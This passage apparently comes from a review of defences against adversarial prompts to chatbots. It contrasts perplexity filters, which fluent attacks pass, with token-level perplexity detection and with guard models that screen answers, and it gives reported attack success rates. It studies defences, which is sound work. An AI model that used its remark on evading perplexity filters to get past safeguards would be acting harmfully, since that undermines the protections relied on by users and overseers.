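Attacks written in fluent language pass perplexity filters. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens in context. This can locate the unusual part of a prompt, but the method still looks for improbable text.

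Defenders have increasingly turned to guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests or answers by their content. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested three kinds of attack on 13 chatbots and found that a guard model that read the chatbots' answers cut the attacks' success rates from 54–77% to 6–18%. Such a model can catch a harmful answer even if the prompt looked ordinary. But its developers have to decide in advance what counts as harmful and supply examples, whereas a perplexity filter needs only a model of normal text.
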